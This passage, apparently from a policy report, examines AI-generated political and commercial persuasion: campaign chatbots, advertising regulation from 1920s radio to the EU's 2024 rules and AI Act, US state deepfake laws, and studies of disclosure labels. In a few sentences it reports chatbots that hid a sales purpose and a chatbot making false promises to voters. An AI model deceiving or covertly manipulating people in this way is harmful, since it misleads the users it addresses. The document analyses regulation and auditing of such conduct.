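Conversations with chatbots are even harder to scrutinise. Deseret News describes Convos, a company that lets campaigns create personalised chatbots. The chatbot's answers depend on what a voter asks, and she may mention her health, her religion or how she voted last time. Publishing the conversation would make the campaign more accountable but reduce her privacy. A conversation by text message may never pass through an advertising platform.

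An archive could instead hold the chatbot's instructions, the name of the model and the facts the campaign gave it. Researchers could then question the chatbot while posing as different kinds of voter. This would reveal a policy of telling renters one thing and landlords another, but it could easily miss rare errors. If a chatbot makes a false promise in one conversation in a thousand, researchers who run 500 test conversations have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing none. Over 100,000 real conversations, the chatbot would make about 100.

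### Who gains from the change?

Broadcasting's single message left many people out. Suppose a shop sells parts for an old sewing machine that one household in a thousand owns. At $25 per thousand households, television advertising would cost the shop $25 for each owner it reached. If the shop can find an online audience in which one household in ten owns the machine, it pays only 50 cents per owner, even at $50 per thousand. The owners also gain, because they learn where to get the parts. Tailoring can help them further, for example by putting the advertisement in a language they read.

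People may want such advertising more than they admit. Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, analysed an experiment in which a search engine made advertisements less prominent for some of its 3.3 million American users. Users' behaviour suggested that they preferred the version with more prominent advertisements. Newer websites were more likely to advertise, as were newer restaurants in the Zomato experiment. New businesses have no reputation to rely on, so they would be harmed most if advertising became less believable.

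In politics, LaChapelle and Tucker expect cheap tools to help campaigns that can't afford a large digital team. Tech Policy Press' *Forget Deepfakes* similarly suggests that using AI to analyse what voters are saying could give state and local candidates information that only national campaigns used to have. Nathan Sanders suggests in Tech Policy Press' *What You Need to Know About Generative AI’s Emerging Role* that a candidate's chatbot could be most useful in local races, where voters may struggle to find out what the candidates stand for.

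Small advertisers also no longer need a television network to accept their advertisements, but they do need Meta, Google or another large platform to show them. A few companies therefore still control access to most of the audience. Larger rivals can use the same cheap tools, and they have more money to buy impressions and more staff to check the results.

The risks may also be greatest in small races. *A policy framework to govern the use of generative AI* (Perault and Brennen, 2023) suggests that AI-made advertisements may have more effect there. Opponents and reporters would look for conflicting promises in a presidential candidate's messages, but perhaps not in those of a candidate for a town council. A local campaign that wanted voters to trust its tailored messages could publish every version on its website, along with the instructions it gave its chatbot.

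## What rules followed broadcast advertising, and what rules apply to generated persuasion?

The Radio Act of 1927, passed less than five years after the first advertisement on WEAF, required American radio stations to tell listeners who had paid for a broadcast. Congress took the idea from a 1912 law that made newspapers mark paid articles as advertisements. Candidates had bought airtime in the 1924 presidential campaign, and members of Congress feared that station owners would favour one side. Under the Act, if a station let one candidate use its airtime, it had to give rivals for the same office an equal opportunity, and it could not censor what any of them said. The Communications Act of 1934 kept these rules, which still apply.

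Payola, the practice of record companies paying disc jockeys to play their records, went on for longer. It dated from at least the 1940s, and Congress acted in 1960, after the quiz-show hearings drew attention to dishonesty in broadcasting. The law required anyone who paid or accepted money to get something on the air to tell the station, which had to tell the audience. Offenders faced up to a year in prison.

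Cigarette makers were among radio's biggest sponsors by the end of the 1920s. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. Three years later the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American stations, ruled that stations carrying cigarette advertisements must give time to the case against smoking. Congress then banned cigarette advertisements on radio and television from 2 January 1971. Stations then dropped most of the anti-smoking messages too, and cigarette consumption per adult, which had been falling, rose slightly for the next few years.

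Britain set limits on television advertising before the first commercial appeared. The 1954 law that created commercial television kept advertisements separate from programmes and banned political advertising, and the regulator allowed an average of six minutes of commercials an hour. In 1989 a European directive limited commercials to 12 minutes in any hour. A 2007 directive allowed product placement in films, drama, sport and light entertainment, but not in children's programmes, and generally required a notice to viewers.

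| Practice | Began | Rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising on American radio | 1922 | Naming the sponsor, 1927 | 5 years |
| Candidates buying radio time | 1924 | Equal opportunities, 1927 | 3 years |
| Payments to disc jockeys | 1940s | Disclosure, 1960 | more than 10 years |
| Cigarette advertising on radio | 1920s | Ban, 1971 | more than 40 years |
| Commercials on British television | 1955 | Limit on time, 1955 | none |
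| Product placement like that in *E.T.* | 1982 or earlier | European conditions, 2007 | at least 25 years |

These delays are approximate, because payola and product placement are both older than broadcasting.

### What a licence gave the regulator

In 1926 a court ruled that Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover had no power to assign wavelengths. Some 200 new stations opened within months, and many of them drowned each other out. The Radio Act of 1927 limited station licences to three years and created a commission that could refuse to renew them if a station did not serve the public interest.

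John Brinkley, a doctor who owned a radio station in Kansas, read letters from sick listeners on air and prescribed medicines by number. Pharmacists sold the medicines and paid him a share. In 1930 the Federal Radio Commission refused to renew his licence, which took him off the air without a criminal trial. He moved to a powerful transmitter just across the Mexican border and continued broadcasting.

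In 1969 the US Supreme Court upheld a rule that made stations let people they had attacked reply on air, partly because far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies. In 1974 it struck down a similar rule for newspapers, which need no licence.

Someone who runs a language model doesn't need a frequency or a licence. Once an open model is on people's own computers, no regulator can switch it off, and the user may be in another country, as Brinkley was. But the messages still have to reach people, usually through a large platform or a telephone network. Those companies have offices and revenue within a government's jurisdiction, so many of the new rules apply to them. A platform can respond to a rule by dropping political advertising, which is a small part of its business, whereas a broadcaster that gave up its licence would have to close.

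### The EU's rules for political advertising

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers advertisements by or for politicians and parties, unless they are purely private or commercial. It also covers paid messages from anyone that are designed to influence a vote or a law.

Each advertisement needs a notice with details such as how much the sponsor spent and the election concerned. If the sender used personal data to choose the audience, the notice must also describe the groups targeted, the kinds of data used and any use of AI in the targeting or delivery. The regulation provides for a public archive that keeps every online political advertisement for seven years, much as Titova proposed.

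A sender can use personal data to target an online political advertisement only if three conditions hold:

- The organisation responsible for the data collected it from the person directly.
- The person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
- The targeting does not involve profiling based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions.

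A party therefore can't buy a list of voters from a data broker and target them online, or show an advertisement about hospitals to people whose browsing suggests that they have cancer. It can still advertise on a website whose readers are likely to be interested, because that doesn't use personal data. People who refuse consent must be able to use the service without political advertising.

The regulation restricts the targeting of advertisements but not their content. A party could write a thousand versions of a message if it followed the rules on data and published a notice with each. It is less clear how the rules apply to a chatbot that learns about a voter only from what she types. Fines can reach 6 per cent of a company's annual worldwide turnover, but breaches of the targeting rules fall under data protection law, where the maximum is €20 million or 4 per cent of turnover, whichever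 is higher.

### Meta and Google leave the market

Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU rather than follow these rules. Google said the definition of political advertising was so broad that it could not reliably identify everything covered, and that there was no dependable list of local elections in all 27 countries (Kroeber-Riel, 2024, *An update on political advertising in the European Union*). Meta objected mainly to the limits on targeting, which it said would make advertisements less relevant (*Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU*, 2025). Meta's ban took effect on 6 October 2025. Politicians can still post for free, but can't pay Meta to show their posts to more people.

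Dachwitz (2026) argued in *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* ("With their ban, Meta and Google help the AfD"), a commentary on the German site netzpolitik.org, that the companies stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU out of calculation and could have complied with its regulation. *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026), by Who Targets Me, a group that campaigns for openness in political advertising, also argues that the AfD, Germany's main far-right party, benefited, but puts more of the blame on the regulation. The group reports that German parties and other political actors spent about €14 million on online advertisements in the three months before the 2025 federal election, of which the AfD accounted for 2.75 per cent. The Greens spent about ten times as much as the AfD, so they lost more when the advertisements stopped.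 The AfD could still reach people through unpaid posts and sympathetic influencers.

These figures show which parties lost a campaigning tool, but they do not measure lost votes. Randomised tests of online political advertisements have found very small effects on voting, so the ban probably shifted few votes. The loss of information is clearer, because Meta's archive used to show who had paid for an advertisement and how much, whereas nobody has to publish such details for an unpaid post.

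Politicians were still advertising on Meta in September, although the company rejected such advertisements when it became aware of them, according to The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026). Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) described systemic failures by social media companies to enforce their rules during Hungary's election in April. In November the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, called a meeting to review the regulation's first year. The meeting's aims included making the law clearer and easier to comply with, according to the European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026).

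### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers commercial as well as political persuasion. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

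The test of harm excludes a lot of hidden selling. Some chatbots in the experiment with sponsored books hid their purpose, but getting a less suitable novel is hardly a significant harm. Using the same methods to sell ruinous loans would be more likely to break the law.

The act's other rules on persuasion are mostly about disclosure. The table shows when each applies. It is based on the European Commission's summary, EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), which covers changes made this summer.

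| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Labelling deepfakes and some AI-written text | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI output so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |

The act also classes AI systems meant to influence how people vote as "high-risk", which brings stricter duties, but the EU has postponed most of those until December 2027.

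A video like Paxton's fake scene with Talarico would need a label in the EU. An obviously satirical or artistic work that contains a deepfake needs only a notice that does not spoil the work, according to EdLaw's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*.

The rule for text is narrower. According to Reed Smith's *Always read the label*, it covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A party can therefore leave the label off one generic message that it has checked, but not off thousands of versions that nobody has read. It is uncertain whether a message sent privately to one voter counts as published. An ordinary shoe advertisement is unlikely to concern a matter of public interest, so it probably needs no visible label even if a model wrote it.

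These duties began less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, about as quickly as Congress acted on radio. However, the European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) found that EU law on online advertising still has gaps, and warned that AI could worsen the market's existing problems.

### American states without a federal rule

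Congress has passed no law on AI in political advertisements. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, called federal legislation "essentially nonexistent". In 2024 the FCC proposed requiring broadcasters to announce when a political advertisement contained AI-generated material, but it never adopted the rule. That same year, the Federal Election Commission decided that its existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate's campaign was enough.

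The FCC did act on telephone calls. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Less than three weeks later, the FCC ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls covered cloned voices, so callers generally need consent before using one to ring a mobile phone. This requirement would make it hard for an American campaign to copy the mass calls that Indian candidates made that spring.

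More than two dozen states have laws on deepfakes in elections. Some ban deceptive ones shortly before a vote, while others require a notice. Texas passed the first in 2019, but it covers only the last 30 days before an election, and Paxton posted his video more than seven weeks before polling day. In 2024 California passed a ban covering the last 120 days, but a federal judge struck it down in August 2025 for violating the right to free speech. California also requires political committees to disclose AI-generated material in their advertisements.

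Satire is a common defence. Walker reports that New York Democrats asked election officials to investigate an advertisement by the Republican candidate for governor because it lacked the state's required label. The candidate replied that it was satire. Ridout, Fowler and Franz (2026) point out in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* that differences between state laws help explain why so many of the AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms had no label.

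The old broadcasting law can also protect a deceptive advertisement. It bars stations from censoring candidates, so a station that sells time to a candidate can't reject the advertisement for being false. The station could refuse the same advertisement from an outside group.

Since June 2026, New York has required commercial advertisements to carry a clear notice if they include a "synthetic performer", meaning an AI-made figure that looks like a human performer but is not recognisable as any real one. The fine is $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 after that. The law exempts audio advertisements, and it would probably not cover the digital double in the Indian WhatsApp experiment, because it copied a real spokesperson. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to sell something or influence a vote while misleading people into thinking it is human.

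### What the companies allow

Private companies set many of the rules that American campaigns face. Google requires advertisers to disclose synthetic or digitally altered content in election advertisements. In November 2023 Meta barred political advertisers from using its own generative tools, although they could still upload advertisements made with other tools. Meta also requires political advertisers to prove their identity and name whoever is paying.

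Companies that make language models restrict political uses to different degrees. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic had a similarly broad ban, but in September 2025 it narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting.

Congressional campaigns have reportedly paid for AI subscriptions anyway. A payment in a campaign's accounts doesn't show whether staff used the model to tidy a spreadsheet or to write to voters. The company can look for signs of campaigning in what its customers type, but a speech for a candidate may look much like a student's essay about one. A campaign can also avoid these rules altogether by running an open model on its own computers.

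### Does an "AI-generated" label weaken a message?

Most of these laws rely on disclosure. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested whether disclosure makes people harder to persuade. In 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing about the author.

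The messages moved support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Labelling them as AI-written made almost no difference compared with no label, although the margin of error includes a reduction of up to 1.7 points, roughly a sixth of the effect. Nearly 95 per cent of the group shown the AI label believed that an AI had written the message, so participants had not simply missed the label.

Calling the model an "expert" may have offset some distrust, and the researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors. A label without the word "expert" might reduce persuasion more, especially on a message with uncorrected errors. There was also some sign that older people were less persuaded by a message labelled as AI-written than by one labelled as human-written.

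Other studies have found that labels do reduce persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when a label said that AI had written them, but the experiment didn't measure whether people changed their opinions.

Labels seem to matter more for pictures. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI images. In their first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, and a label calling the image manipulated reduced it by 0.27. The "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share the post.

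A label has more effect on a fake picture than on an argument, perhaps because an argument for paying student athletes is just as good or bad whoever wrote it, while a photograph is evidence only if the scene happened. However, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* cites earlier work on fact-checking in which labelling some false stories made the unlabelled ones seem truer. Voters who expect a notice on AI videos may likewise be more willing to believe a video without one.

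A label can also put people off before they take in the message, as in the field study on Google's display network, where labels reduced clicks. Gallegos and colleagues could not have found this effect because they tested people who had already read the message.

### Warning people about bias

A warning about a chatbot's political bias has a clearer effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 then tried to persuade each of them of the economists' view in a three-round conversation.

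Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest warning added true details about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, such as his political donations, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Without a warning, the conversation reduced agreement with the mistaken view by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it reduced agreement by 0.86 points, an effect 28 per cent smaller (margin of error 16 to 40). The milder warning reduced the effect by 23 per cent. Both weakened the effect more than a general notice that AI systems can be biased.

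Among people who had been most attached to the mistaken view, 34 per cent of those who saw no warning gave it up completely, compared with 22 per cent of those who saw the strongest warning. People who saw the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more with the chatbot. They seem to have resisted by looking for objections, as people do when they recognise a sales pitch.

This result would be hard to turn into a labelling rule. The warning made people less willing to accept what most economists believe, and it would presumably work as well against an honest chatbot as against a dishonest one. A party could use the warning to discredit any model that contradicted its claims. The experiment also covered only one short conversation with one model, and people might stop noticing a warning they saw every day.

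None of these experiments measured how disclosure affects senders. A candidate who has to put his name on a false advertisement may decide not to run it, and a public archive gives his opponents a chance to answer. A label could therefore change which messages readers receive even if it does not make them harder to persuade.
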